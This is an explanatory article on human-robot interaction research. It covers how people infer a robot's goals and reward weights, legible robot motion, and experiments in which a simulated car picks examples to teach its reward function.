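# How robots and AI agents can show people what they want, and whether people then understand it

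## What it means to know what a robot wants, and how that is tested

A robot, or a software agent such as a game-playing program, chooses its actions to pursue an objective. Here, what a robot "wants" means that objective and implies nothing about feelings. Its designers may have written the objective down, or the machine may have learned it from data. Either way, the people who ride in the machine, work beside it or supervise it usually see only its behaviour. Researchers in human-robot interaction have looked for ways to help those people understand the objective correctly, and to test whether they do.

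*Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) describes a passenger in a self-driving car that must change lanes quickly to make a right turn. The car suddenly brakes and merges behind another car, where a more aggressive car would have sped up and merged in front. A passenger who knows that the car prioritizes safety far above speed expects the braking. Anyone else is surprised, possibly frightened, and might grab the wheel for no good reason. When a robot is still learning its objective from a person, knowing what it has learned so far also helps that person teach it. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) points out that people teach a robot more efficiently if they can see where its understanding of their wishes falls short.

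### Rewards, policies and action values

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from a score. A *state* is the situation at one moment, which for the car is the layout of the lanes and the position and speed of every vehicle. An *action* is something the agent can do, and a *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The *reward function* is the rule that scores outcomes. The agent acts to maximize its total score over the period it plans for, so it may accept a poor next step to get better ones later. In *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017), the robot's reward function has a set of parameters that the person does not know and has to work out.

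Those parameters are usually weights. Researchers commonly write the reward function as a weighted sum of *features*, the measurable aspects of a situation that count for or against an outcome:

R = w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Each φ is the amount of one feature, and each *feature weight* w is the number of points that one unit of the feature adds or takes away. An imaginary delivery robot scores its trips on two features, minutes of travel and bumps in the road, with weights of −2 per minute and −5 per bump. At a junction, it can turn left into a smooth street that takes 2 minutes but leads only to a road with 9 more minutes and 2 bumps. It can also turn right into a street with 4 minutes and 1 bump, followed by 4 smooth minutes. Left scores better on the next street alone (−4 against −13), but right scores better over the whole trip (−21 against −32), so the robot turns right.

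Those two totals are *action values*, also called Q-values. An action value is the total future reward an agent expects if it takes a given action now and follows its policy afterwards.

A *mental model* is a person's picture of how an agent works, which they use to predict what it will do. It need not contain numbers. Huang and colleagues expect users to have only a qualitative sense of the trade-offs a robot makes, not to be able to write them as an equation.

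### Reading an objective from behaviour

The most obvious way to form a mental model of a robot is to watch it. Engineers have a formal version of this, which they built so that robots could learn from people. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) means working backwards from observed behaviour to the reward function that would explain it. In the Bayesian form that Dragan describes, the observer starts with a belief b about which parameters θ the agent might have, and revises it after seeing the agent act:

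b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · P(actions | θ), where P(actions | θ) ∝ exp(R(actions; θ))

The formula raises or lowers the probability of each candidate set of weights according to how probable the observed actions would be for an agent with those weights. The exponential makes high-scoring behaviour more probable while allowing for mistakes, so one clumsy move does not rule a candidate out. Dragan's robot uses the formula to learn about a person, whereas Huang and colleagues use it to model how a person learns about a robot.

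Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested whether people reason in roughly this way by showing 16 people short animations. A small circle, introduced as a member of an intelligent alien species, moved through a simple maze towards one of three lettered goals. The animation paused partway, and viewers rated how likely each goal was. When the circle went around a solid wall, they rated goals A and B about equally likely. When it took the same path around a wall with a gap, they rated B less likely, because an agent heading for B would have gone through the gap.

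The researchers compared these ratings with several models that compute how a roughly efficient agent would head for each goal and then apply Bayes' rule to infer the goal. The best model, which allows for an occasional change of goal, correlated with people's average ratings at 0.97. In a second experiment, another 16 people judged what the goal had been at an earlier point on the path, and the same model reached 0.95. These correlations alone don't strongly favour the model, because a crude rule (the goal is whatever the circle last moved towards) reached 0.96 and 0.91. Better evidence comes from a small set of trials in which the circle's latest steps fitted A and B equally well. People still rated A nearly twice as likely as B because of a detour the circle had made much earlier, whereas the crude rule predicted about equal ratings.

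A goal in these mazes is a place, whereas the passenger in the car needs to know a trade-off. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016) come closer to that in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*. They propose that people, from early childhood, assume others choose whatever gives the most reward after subtracting the drawbacks, such as effort. In one of their experiments, five-year-olds watched a puppet choose crackers over cookies when both were equally near, and cookies over crackers when the cookies were nearer. The children said that the puppet preferred crackers, although it had chosen each snack once. In another experiment, two puppets took cookies from a low box and left the crackers on a high one. The children knew that one puppet liked crackers better and that the other liked both the same. When asked which puppet could not climb, they picked the one that preferred crackers.

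The theory implies that some choices reveal more than others. Someone who climbs to a top shelf for an orange must want it a good deal, while someone who takes one from the table might want it a lot or hardly at all. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues note that the theory describes how people think others decide, and that this thinking can be mistaken. For example, observers may assume that other people find an action as hard or unpleasant as they would themselves. The risk is presumably greater with robots. A passenger who hates delay may assume that the car was built to give the same priority to avoiding it.

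### Why behaviour leaves the objective open

Even a flawless observer can learn only so much about what a robot wants. Suppose the delivery robot must choose between a 10-minute route with one bump and a 13-minute route with none. If each minute scores −2 and each bump −5, the routes total −25 and −26, and the robot takes the bumpy one. If each bump scores −7 instead, the totals become −27 and −26, and it takes the smooth one.

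An onlooker who sees the robot take the bumpy route can therefore conclude only that it weighs a bump less heavily than three extra minutes. The robot would have made the same choice with a weight of −1 or −5.9 per bump. A different choice can narrow the range. Given a 10-minute route with a bump and a 12-minute route without one, the robot with the original weights takes the smooth route (−24 against −25), so it must weigh a bump more heavily than two extra minutes. Together, the two observations show that a bump is equivalent to between two and three extra minutes, and the true figure is two and a half.

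Watching the robot for longer would not reveal the exact weights. Doubling both, to −4 and −10, doubles every score but keeps the routes in the same order, so every choice stays the same. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) calls the reward functions that remain possible the *consistent reward set* of a policy, meaning all the reward functions under which that policy is optimal. The set includes the reward function that gives zero to everything, because all routes then tie for best and any behaviour is optimal.

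How much an onlooker learns also depends on the situations the agent encounters. Huang and colleagues note that on an empty highway, a car will keep to its lane at the speed limit however it trades off efficiency against distance from other cars. A passenger could ride for hours without learning how it merges, so they had their simulated car choose informative examples to show people.

### Ways to test understanding

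Researchers have several ways to find out whether a person's mental model is right, and these do not all measure the same thing.

In a **prediction test**, the experimenter asks what the agent will do in a situation the person has not seen it in. Huang and colleagues' participants, for instance, picked the car's path from four options and rated their confidence. The passenger in the braking car needed to make a similar prediction. Choosing the situations is difficult. If the delivery robot can take 10 minutes with a bump or 30 minutes without one, a person who thinks it would accept at most one minute's delay to avoid a bump predicts correctly, and so does a person who knows it would accept up to two and a half. If the option without a bump takes 12 minutes instead, only the second person predicts correctly.

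In a **goal identification** test, a person picks the objective an agent was trained on from several candidates. Scores depend heavily on the wrong answers included. People can easily tell a robot trained only for speed from one trained to avoid every bump, but they may be unable to tell apart two robots that differ slightly in how heavily they were penalized for bumps. Scores also need to be corrected for guessing, because with four candidates a person who has understood nothing will be right a quarter of the time.

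The most direct test is **reconstruction of the weights**, in which people state how much each feature counts, or at least rank the features. Doubling all the weights doesn't change what the robot prefers, so a fair scoring scheme has to compare ratios rather than raw numbers. Huang and colleagues didn't use this test because they couldn't expect their participants to write down a set of weights. They also decided against asking people to drive as the car would, because people find it much easier to drive like themselves than like someone else.

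**Take-over decisions** are closer to real use. The experimenter shows a person the agent in a situation and asks whether they would leave it in control. Good answers show *appropriate trust*, which means relying on the agent where it acts well and stepping in where it does not. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because the decision depends both on what the person expects the agent to do and on whether they think that is good enough. For example, a nervous person may take over even when they have correctly predicted the robot's next move.

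The last method is **self-report**, which means asking people how well they understand the agent or how much they trust it. Self-reports are very easy to collect, but they measure what people feel, which can differ from what is true, as it did in a study that used the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man.

### Feature alignment and policy alignment

Sanneman and Shah proposed four tests of whether a person understands a reward function, and sorted them by what the person has to reason about. Some work in "feature space", with questions about the features and their weights, and others in "policy space", with questions about behaviour. The 2021 paper was a proposal, without results. In her doctoral thesis, Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, went on to try out four measures of *reward alignment*, the agreement between a person's reward function and an agent's, in an experiment with human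 participants. (The term has since acquired another use. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, mean by it that a reward function accurately encodes what a human stakeholder prefers, which is a question about the design of the agent and not about anybody's understanding of it.)

Sanneman then ran a factor analysis on the scores. This statistical method looks for a small number of underlying quantities that could explain why some scores tend to rise and fall together. The analysis found two. *Feature alignment* is how similar the person's features and weights are to the agent's. *Policy alignment* is how similar the person's policy is to the agent's for a given reward function. Sanneman and Shah had drawn the same distinction beforehand, so the result is partly expected, but it suggests that a single score for "understanding" would blend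 two different things.

The delivery robot example shows how a person can know what a robot wants and still fail to predict what it will do. Suppose someone knows the exact weights, −2 and −5, and has to predict which way the robot will turn at the junction described earlier. If they compare only the next two streets, they will predict a left turn, but the robot will turn right. Their feature alignment is perfect, but their prediction is wrong because they didn't use the weights to compare whole routes. Adding up two routes is easy with a pencil, but planning across a town with forty junctions is much harder.

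The opposite case is a neighbour who has watched the robot for months in a district where every detour around a bump adds at least five minutes. The robot never takes the detour, because it treats a bump as equivalent to only two and a half minutes of delay. The neighbour concludes that it cares only about speed, and predicts every trip correctly. When the robot moves to a district where a detour adds one minute, it begins taking detours, and the neighbour's predictions start to fail. This kind of policy alignment holds only in the environments where someone has checked it. *Value Alignment Verification* includes the same restriction in its formal definition, under which a robot is aligned with a person *in a given environment* if every policy that is optimal under the robot's reward function is also optimal under the person's.

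A person and a robot may not even share a list of features. *Aligning Robot and Human Representations* (2023) argues that it is unreasonable to assume they will, because people judge by whatever matters to them and nobody can specify all of that in advance. In a town where the bumpy streets are also the noisy ones, the neighbour might believe that a robot avoiding bumps dislikes noise. The neighbour would pass every prediction test until the robot came to a street that was loud but smooth. Huang and colleagues assume that the person already knows which features are relevant, and leave to future work how people and robots might come to agree on them.

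## Moving so that the goal is obvious: legible robot motion

The simplest part of an objective for a robot to show is the goal of its current movement. For example, a person and a robot might be clearing a table when the robot starts to reach toward two cups that stand close together. If the person can tell early which cup the robot is reaching for, they can take the other one. Otherwise they have to wait or risk reaching for the same cup.

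An arm that takes the shortest path makes this difficult, because the shortest paths to the two cups are nearly identical for most of the way. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes *predictable* motion, which is what an observer expects when they already know the goal, from *legible* motion, which lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) compares predictable motion to the usual scrawl that friends would expect to find in someone's diary, and legible motion to the more careful, readable handwriting in a note meant for other people.

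### How an observer infers the goal

Like Baker and colleagues in their model of people watching a circle in a maze, the researchers assume that observers expect efficient movement. They express efficiency as a *cost*, such as the length of the path, which the robot tries to keep low. A cost is the reverse of a reward.

Let S be the hand's starting point, Q its current position and G one of the possible goals. C is the cost of the path so far, and V_G(Q) is the lowest possible cost of getting from Q to G. The probability that the observer gives to G is then

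P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) · exp(−C − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

The upper exponential contains the cost of the lowest-cost trip to G that begins with the path the observer has seen. The lower one contains the cost of the lowest-cost trip to G from the start. The difference between these costs measures how much of a detour the robot has made if it is heading for G. A smaller detour makes G more probable. P(G) is how probable the observer thought G was before seeing the robot move, and a final scaling makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1.

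Strictly speaking, the observer should consider every way the robot could complete the movement, including clumsy ones. Dragan and Srinivasa use a standard approximation that needs only the most efficient one.

The *legibility score* of a whole path is a weighted average of the probability that the observer gives to the true goal, G\*, as the movement unfolds:

legibility = ∫ P(G\* | path up to time t) · f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt, with, for example, f(t) = T − t

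T is the duration of the movement, so the weight f(t) is greatest at the start and falls to zero at the end. Early clues count for more because they leave the person time to act.

### Two cups and two paths

Suppose the cups are 40 cm in front of the hand, one 5 cm to the left of centre and the other 5 cm to the right. The robot is going for the right cup, and the observer initially thinks both equally likely. The cost is path length in centimetres. (*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) also uses path length in this formula. Dragan and Srinivasa's own examples use squared speed, which likewise makes a straight line the cheapest path.)

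The path so far is the same length whichever cup is the goal, and both cups are equally far from the start, so these terms cancel out. The probability that the right cup is the goal then depends only on d, how much farther the hand is from the left cup than from the right one. It equals 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

One path runs straight to the cup. The other curves outwards and is 6 cm to the right of centre when the hand is 10 cm forward, 9 cm to the right at 20 cm, and 8 cm to the right at 30 cm.

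| Hand's distance forward | Straight path: d | Straight path: probability of right cup | Outward path: d | Outward path: probability of right cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 0.4 cm | 0.60 | 1.9 cm | 0.87 |
| 20 cm | 1.2 cm | 0.77 | 4.0 cm | 0.98 |
| 30 cm | 3.2 cm | 0.96 | 6.0 cm | over 0.99 |

With weights of 3, 2 and 1 for the three moments, the straight path scores 0.72 and the outward path 0.93. Nearly two-thirds of the difference comes from the first moment, when an observer of the straight path can do little better than guess.

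The outward path is 42.6 cm long and the straight path is 40.3 cm. In the model, a path's probability falls exponentially as its length increases, so an observer who already knew the goal would consider the straight path about ten times as probable as the outward one. The outward path is therefore more legible but less predictable.

A robot can also find such paths itself. In Dragan and Srinivasa's *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), the planner starts with the most predictable path and repeatedly makes small changes that raise its legibility score. The path gradually bends away from the other object. Animators have long used this kind of exaggeration, but nobody programmed it into the planner. The closer together the objects are, the more the path has to bend. If there are three in a row and the goal is the middle one, the straight path is best, because a bend to either side would suggest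 the wrong object.

### Tests with human observers

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the two definitions with 432 people recruited online. The participants watched slowed-down videos of a character reaching for one of two nearby objects. The character was a dot, a two-armed mobile robot named HERB, or a human with the head cropped out to hide their gaze. One video of each character showed a predictable motion and the other showed a legible one.

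Participants who knew the goal drew the path they expected and then rated, from 1 to 7, how well the video matched it. The others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. A wrong guess scored zero, and a correct guess scored more the earlier it came.

Legible motion scored 6.75 on average, compared with 5.73 for predictable motion and 2.5 for random guessing. The difference was statistically significant but small, with the type of motion accounting for about 2% of the variation in scores. The predictable videos matched people's expectations better by 0.8 points on average, but this did not hold for HERB.

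To find out why, the researchers asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach for the object. All five imagined a different path. One thought its hand was so big it would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. This is a serious problem for the method, which has to start from the observer's idea of an efficient movement. People largely agree on how a dot would move efficiently, but apparently not on how an unfamiliar robot would.

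### When exaggeration goes too far

The worked example also shows that the score doesn't penalize long detours, because the cost of the path so far cancels out. With two goals and the squared-speed cost, Dragan and Srinivasa proved that the score can keep rising as the path swings wider and wider. But a real observer would eventually start to wonder whether the robot was broken. They therefore capped the total cost of the path, and they call this limit a *trust region* because the model of the observer can be trusted only within it.

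The researchers tested seven paths of the dot, from a straight line to a path with a cap of 320, and had 297 usable responses. Each participant saw one path and stopped the video when they felt sure of the goal. Scores rose until the cap reached 40 and then levelled off. They did not fall significantly at higher caps, as the researchers had expected them to. But with the widest path, people tended either to guess almost at once or to wait until the end.

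This suggested that the middle of the movement was confusing, so the researchers showed 90 people only the first half of a path and asked them to name the goal and rate their confidence. Confidence, with wrong guesses counted against it, was higher for the path with a cap of 40 than for the straight path or the widest one. People who saw the widest path were also more inclined to think the dot was heading for *neither* object. The first test had not revealed this confusion because people could choose when to answer.

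The right amount of exaggeration presumably varies with the scene and the observer, and the cap of 40 has no meaning outside this set-up. Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, built a motion generator that can be adjusted from deliberately ambiguous to highly legible. They have tested it only in simulation, without human observers.

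### What later studies found

Dragan's doctoral thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (2015), tested the two kinds of motion in a physical task that people and a robot did together, which is harder than watching a video. It reported better task performance and more trust and comfort with legible motion. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites later work by other researchers, which found that legible motion makes people feel safer and more comfortable. However, people could feel this way about a robot without knowing its goal.

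Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, measured users' knowledge directly. Their system helps people with motor impairments steer a robot arm with a joystick. The robot guesses which object the user wants and helps move the arm towards it. The user knows the goal but can't tell whether the robot has guessed it, so they may keep steering unnecessarily. At each moment, the legible version of the system favours movements that would be much more probable for the goal it has guessed than for the most easily confused alternative.

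In a simulation with 20 participants, the researchers paused the movement halfway and asked which of two objects the robot had inferred as the goal. With ordinary assistance, people were right in 54% of trials, close to chance. With moderately legible motion they were right in 96%, and with strongly legible motion in 99%. The effect is far larger than in the 2013 work, probably because the two objects lay in almost the same direction from the start, so ordinary motion gave few clues about the goal.

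In a test with a real arm and 15 participants, legible motion reduced the effort people put into the joystick by 27% but increased the average movement time from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds. Some participants in the simulation found the strongest exaggeration too assertive and preferred the moderate version. Liu and colleagues did not test cases where the robot is confident about the wrong goal. Legible motion should help the user notice the mistake, but a robot that pushes firmly towards the wrong object may also be harder to correct.

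*Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) shows that what a robot reveals about its intent can matter more than how clearly it reveals it. In the study, 45 people walked back and forth along a hallway two metres wide while a robot came towards them. One version of the robot made its destination legible, which in a hallway means driving straight ahead, so legible and predictable motion are the same there. Participants complained that this robot "ignored my location". They rated its competence at 4.6 out of 9, against about 5.7 for two versions that signalled which side they would pass on and adapted to the person's movements. People also walked more smoothly around those two.

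A pedestrian already knows the robot is going to the end of the hallway, but needs to know whether it will pass on the left or the right. Yet when Goyal and colleagues asked people whether they could quickly tell where the robot wanted to go, the ratings did not differ significantly between versions. In a second experiment, also with 45 people, legible motion still helped people walk smoothly when they were distracted, but their ratings did not consistently reflect this benefit.

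### Timing, confidence and other hidden states

The observer model works for any hidden fact that would change how a robot moves, such as the rest of its plan. Suppose the most efficient first step of a task leaves two about equally good ways to continue. The robot can instead choose a slightly less efficient first step that leaves only one sensible way to continue. Dragan reports that people found it easier to coordinate with robots that planned this way.

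A robot can also express confidence without changing its path. Zhou, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2018), in *Expressive Robot Motion Timing*, filmed an arm carrying a cup along one fixed path with 20 different timings. They first asked 61 people to describe the robot in their own words, to avoid suggesting answers. Many called it careful, hesitant or deliberate. The researchers then asked 40 people to rate fast and slow movements with and without a pause. A pause made the robot seem less competent, less confident and less natural. Higher speed made the robot seem somewhat more confident and the cup seem lighter, but didn't significantly affect how competent the robot seemed.

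To explain the effect on confidence, the researchers proposed that people imagine the robot gathering information as it moves, and seeing best when it is still. The robot in this model tries to minimize

C = k·T + 1/τ_f

where T is the duration, k is how much the robot cares about time, and τ_f is its *precision* at the end, meaning how certain it is by then. A robot that is certain from the start gains little by slowing down. One that stops halfway must have had something to find out, so the observer infers that it began with low confidence.

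The model's predictions correlated with people's average ratings at 0.86, compared with about 0.3 when the researchers fitted it to random data. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, because there were only eight timings and the researchers tuned three parameters on the same ratings. The timings were also preset, so the experiment shows how confident a robot looks, not whether people can detect its actual confidence. A robot that pauses because its software is slow would presumably look just as unsure.

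### One movement at a time

A person who sees the arm swing out to the right knows which cup it will pick up, but not whether the robot would carry a full cup over a laptop to save two seconds, or how much room it would leave for someone's elbow. Those choices depend on the feature weights in the robot's reward function, and a person can learn almost nothing about those weights from watching it reach for one of two cups on an otherwise empty table.

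Exaggeration may even mislead people about the weights. Someone who thought the outward path was the robot's ordinary way of moving could conclude that it gives little weight to distance, when it traveled the extra 2.3 cm only to make its goal clear. To reveal the weights themselves, a robot has to choose whole situations to show people, as Huang and colleagues' simulated car did.

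## A self-driving car that picks examples to teach its reward function

The simulated car that Huang and colleagues used always takes the path that scores best under its reward function, and a computer program chooses which traffic situations people see. Because the car never exaggerates its movements, people can take its behaviour at face value. They can't safely do that with a robot arm that swings wide to signal which cup it will pick up.

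Huang's doctoral thesis, *Optimizing for Robot Transparency* (2019), describes the car experiments in detail and introduces the idea with a robot on a small grid. The robot earns 10 points for reaching a dark blue square and 1 point for a light blue one, and loses 10 points for entering a grey one. The viewer doesn't know which blue square is worth more or whether entering a grey square loses points, which leaves four possible reward functions. If the robot starts next to the dark blue square, it steps straight onto it, and the viewer learns nothing about the grey squares. If it starts next to the light blue square, it goes all the way around the grey squares to reach the dark blue one, so the viewer learns both that dark blue is worth more and that grey squares lose points.

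Researchers call this *machine teaching* or *algorithmic teaching*, which means choosing the examples that best teach a given learner a known target. People do something similar when they teach. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) found in two experiments that people perform a task differently when trying to teach it, and that standard IRL algorithms learn better from these deliberate demonstrations. Dragan gives the example of a gymnastics coach, who demonstrates a move to a pupil differently from how the coach would perform it at the Olympics. In the car experiments, the robot is the teacher and the person is the learner.

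### The car and its traffic situations

The car drives on a three-lane highway with one other vehicle. It always starts in the middle lane at the same speed, and its goal is either to merge into the right lane or to drive straight on. The researchers varied this goal and the other vehicle's lane, distance and speed, which gave 21,216 situations. In two-thirds of them, the car can reach its goal without interacting with the other vehicle. The remaining 7,072 fall into three classes, each with two possible strategies.

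| Class | Situations | What happens | Possible strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 3,536 | The car has to enter the right lane, where the other vehicle is | Speed up and merge in front, or slow down and merge behind |
| Braking | 1,768 | The other vehicle is ahead in the same lane | Stay behind it, or change lanes to pass |
| Tailgating | 1,768 | The other vehicle is behind in the same lane | Speed up, or change lanes |

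The reward function has five features, all of which lower the reward: closeness to the other vehicle (weight −64), acceleration (−0.1), deviation from the initial speed (−1), turning (−0.1) and distance from the goal (−0.5). The researchers chose these weights to produce a car that is *not* overly careful about keeping its distance. The −64 isn't comparable with the other weights, because they rescaled the other four features to run from 0 to 1 and left closeness in different units. A passenger who read the five weights could easily think the car was extremely cautious.

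### Choosing the most informative examples

The program keeps track of what an imaginary viewer would believe after each example. This viewer considers 1,000 possible sets of weights and initially thinks them all equally probable. Let θ be one of these candidates, and let ξ₁ to ξₙ be the paths the car takes in the first n situations. Applying the Bayesian rule from earlier to each path in turn gives the viewer's belief:

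P(θ | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) ∝ P(θ) · P(ξ₁ | θ) · … · P(ξₙ | θ)

P(ξ | θ) is the probability the viewer would give a path ξ if the car had the weights θ. The aim is to make the viewer's probability for the car's true weights, θ\*, as high as possible.

Comparing every combination of examples would take too long, because there are more than 1.5 trillion ways to choose just three situations. The program therefore chooses situations *greedily*, one at a time. It calculates how probable θ\* would become after each situation and keeps the one that raises this probability most. It then updates the viewer's belief and searches again, until no situation raises the probability further or it has chosen ten.

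The delivery robot, for example, treats a bump as equivalent to 2.5 minutes of delay. Suppose a viewer thinks the figure could be 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 or 4.5 minutes, all equally likely. The robot can demonstrate one of four choices, in which avoiding a bump takes 1, 2, 3 or 5 extra minutes.

| Extra time to avoid the bump | What the robot does | Figures still possible | Probability of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
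| 1 minute | Avoids it | 1.5, 2.5, 4.5 | 33% |
| 2 minutes | Avoids it | 2.5, 4.5 | 50% |
| 3 minutes | Drives over it | 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 | 33% |
| 5 minutes | Drives over it | 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 4.5 | 25% |

The program would choose the 2-minute detour first and then the 3-minute one, which rules out 4.5 and leaves only the correct figure. This viewer would learn nothing from the 5-minute detour, no matter how many times the robot declines it.

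Each demonstration in the table limits what the weights can be. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) builds on the same principle and uses the term "knowledge component" for what each limit teaches. For a robot vacuum cleaner, one such component might be how much farther it will travel to keep its distance from furniture.

Choosing examples greedily can miss the best combination, but if the viewer rules candidates out completely, the greedy set is guaranteed to rule out at least 63% as many as the best set of the same size. This is because an example rules out the same candidates whenever it appears. Showing other examples first therefore can't increase the number of additional candidates it rules out, a property called *submodularity*.

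### Viewers who can't tell similar paths apart

Earlier work on teaching reward functions to machines assumed *exact inference*. An exact learner sets P(ξ | θ) to 1 if no other path scores higher under θ, and to 0 otherwise. It therefore rules out any candidate θ that would have produced even a slightly different path.

When the program assumes that people learn this way, it shows them only one example. Every incorrect candidate would have led to a path at least slightly different from the real one in that situation, so in theory the viewer knows the weights. But a person watching a video can't see a difference of a few centimetres, and certainly can't work out the best path for 1,000 reward functions.

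Huang and colleagues therefore modelled viewers who make *approximate* inferences. These viewers judge each candidate by the distance d between the path they saw and the path that would have been best under that candidate. The researchers considered two ways in which the distance might affect their beliefs:

- **Deterministic:** P(ξ | θ) ∝ 1 if d ≤ τ, and 0 otherwise. The viewer keeps every candidate within the tolerance τ and rejects the rest.
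- **Probabilistic:** P(ξ | θ) ∝ exp(−λ·d). The viewer never quite rejects a candidate, but finds it less probable the greater the distance. The number λ controls how quickly the probability falls.

Suppose there are four candidates, whose best paths are on average 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 2 metres from the path the car took. With a tolerance of half a metre and a λ of 1 per metre, the viewers would end up with these beliefs:

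| Distance from the observed path | Exact | Deterministic | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m (the true weights) | 100% | 33% | 37% |
| 0.1 m | 0% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.4 m | 0% | 33% | 25% |
| 2 m | 0% | 0% | 5% |

Both approximate viewers need more examples to separate the first three candidates.

The researchers also tried three definitions of distance. The *reward-based* distance is how many fewer points the observed path scores than the best one under θ. It suits a viewer who has trouble telling a very good path from a perfect one. The *Euclidean* distance is the physical distance between the two paths, averaged over time. It suits a viewer who confuses paths that look alike. The *strategy-based* distance is zero if both paths follow the same strategy and infinite if they don't, as if people noticed only whether the car merged in front or behind. The deterministic and probabilistic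 rules give the same result when the distance is zero or infinite, so there are five approximate models instead of six.

### The link to maximum-entropy IRL

The probabilistic reward-based model turns out to be equivalent to *maximum-entropy IRL*, a well-known method by which robots learn from human demonstrations. It uses the same exponential rule as the Bayesian form of IRL described earlier, with the added factor λ:

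P(ξ | θ) ∝ exp(λ·R(ξ; θ))

R(ξ; θ) is the total reward of the path ξ under the weights θ. Let ξ_θ be the best path under those weights. The reward-based distance is then R(ξ_θ; θ) − R(ξ; θ), and

exp(−λ·d) = exp(λ·R(ξ; θ)) / exp(λ·R(ξ_θ; θ))

For a given candidate and situation, the denominator is the same for every path the car might take, so it doesn't affect how probable one path is compared with another. The two formulas give identical results if each is scaled so that the probabilities of all the paths add up to 1.

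The mathematics is the same as in maximum-entropy IRL, where the demonstrator is imperfect, but here the car drives perfectly and the viewer judges it imperfectly. The researchers left out the final scaling in their experiments because they found it made very little difference.

### How forgiving is a human viewer?

Nobody knew what values of τ and λ would fit real people, so the researchers tried powers of ten from 0.00001 to 100,000. They kept the value that led the program to choose the most examples, as long as the examples after the first raised the probability of the true weights by at least 0.1. They based this method on their expectation that people can learn from examples but need several, not on measurements of people.

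Huang showed with simulated viewers that the choice matters a good deal. Viewers twice as forgiving as the program assumed learned almost nothing from any set of examples, while those half as forgiving usually did well with examples chosen for either reward-based or Euclidean viewers.

Other simulations showed why exact inference is a poor model of people. A simulated viewer that used exact inference learned the true weights from every set of examples, even a random one, so if people learned this way, the car's choice of examples wouldn't matter. The approximate viewers learned very little from the random set, and each did best with the examples chosen for it. Examples chosen for a Euclidean viewer also worked fairly well for most of the others.

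### The test with people

Huang and colleagues recruited 191 people online and divided them into six groups, one for the exact model and one for each approximate model. Each group watched the examples that the program had chosen under its model. Participants then saw six new situations, each with four possible paths, and picked the path that best matched the car's driving style. Two of the four paths followed each strategy, so someone who knew, for example, that the car would merge behind still had to choose between two paths. The researchers excluded 30 people who couldn't say afterwards what the car's two possible goals had been, which left 161.

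Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They gained that many points for a correct answer and lost that many for a wrong one. Someone who guessed every time with a confidence of 4 would average −2 points.

The group that saw examples chosen for a deterministic, Euclidean viewer did best. It scored significantly higher than the group that saw the exact model's single example (p = .025). If the two sets of examples were equally good, a difference this large would occur in only 2.5% of such experiments. But the researchers chose this model for the comparison because it had scored highest, and the best of five groups will tend to look good even if all five methods are equally useful. A simple correction, multiplying the p-value by the number of models, gives .125, which is not significant. Most of the other approximate models did little better than exact inference.

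The Euclidean model may have done well because people judge a path by how it looks rather than by how many points it would score, and because they notice how close the car gets to another vehicle even when the strategy is the same. However, the evidence that the definition of distance made any difference is weak (p = .07), and whether the viewer model was deterministic or probabilistic had no detectable effect. The published analysis also reports 163 degrees of freedom, which is slightly odd because that number should be smaller than the number of scores, and there were only 161 participants. Perhaps the analysis counted the strategy-based group twice, once as deterministic and once as probabilistic.

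People who saw more examples did not score higher. Some groups saw one example and others saw as many as eight, but the correlation between the number of examples and the score was only .03.

The researchers also showed another 33 people the car in eight randomly chosen situations, and kept the data from 28 of them. This group represented passengers who learn from whatever happens on the road. People who saw examples chosen by the best approximate model scored higher than this group, but the difference was not significant (p = .23). The single example chosen by the exact model appeared to be worse than the random ones.

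Everyone in the random group saw the same eight situations, so an unusually helpful or unhelpful set could have affected the result. To reduce this risk, the researchers generated 1,000 random sets and used the one that ranked in the middle for how much it would teach an exact viewer. This may not have helped much, since an exact viewer can learn the weights from almost anything.

No group came close to mastering the car's style. The highest possible score was 7, but Huang plots the groups' average scores on an axis that stops at 1.5. A person who always gave a confidence of 5 would score 1.5 by answering 65% of the questions correctly. That is well above the 25% expected from guessing, but the car would still often surprise such a passenger.

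### People who saw one strategy expected it every time

The answers showed a pattern that none of the models had predicted. People did well on a strategy if they had already seen an example of it, but if they had seen only the opposite strategy, they did worse than people who had seen neither. For example, people who had seen the car merge in front of another vehicle, but never behind one, tended to think it would always merge in front.

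This is a mistake about the reward function. A car with fixed reward weights might merge in front of another vehicle that is far back but merge behind one that is close, because the same trade-off favours different strategies in different traffic. A viewer who reasoned from the weights would expect the car to switch between them.

The researchers measured the pattern by counting "helpful" examples. If people had seen a strategy, the count was the number of examples of it. If they hadn't, it was minus the number of examples of the opposite strategy. For instance, if people saw three examples of merging in front and none of merging behind, the count would be +3 for questions where the car merges in front and −3 for questions where it merges behind. This count had a correlation of .83 with people's scores.

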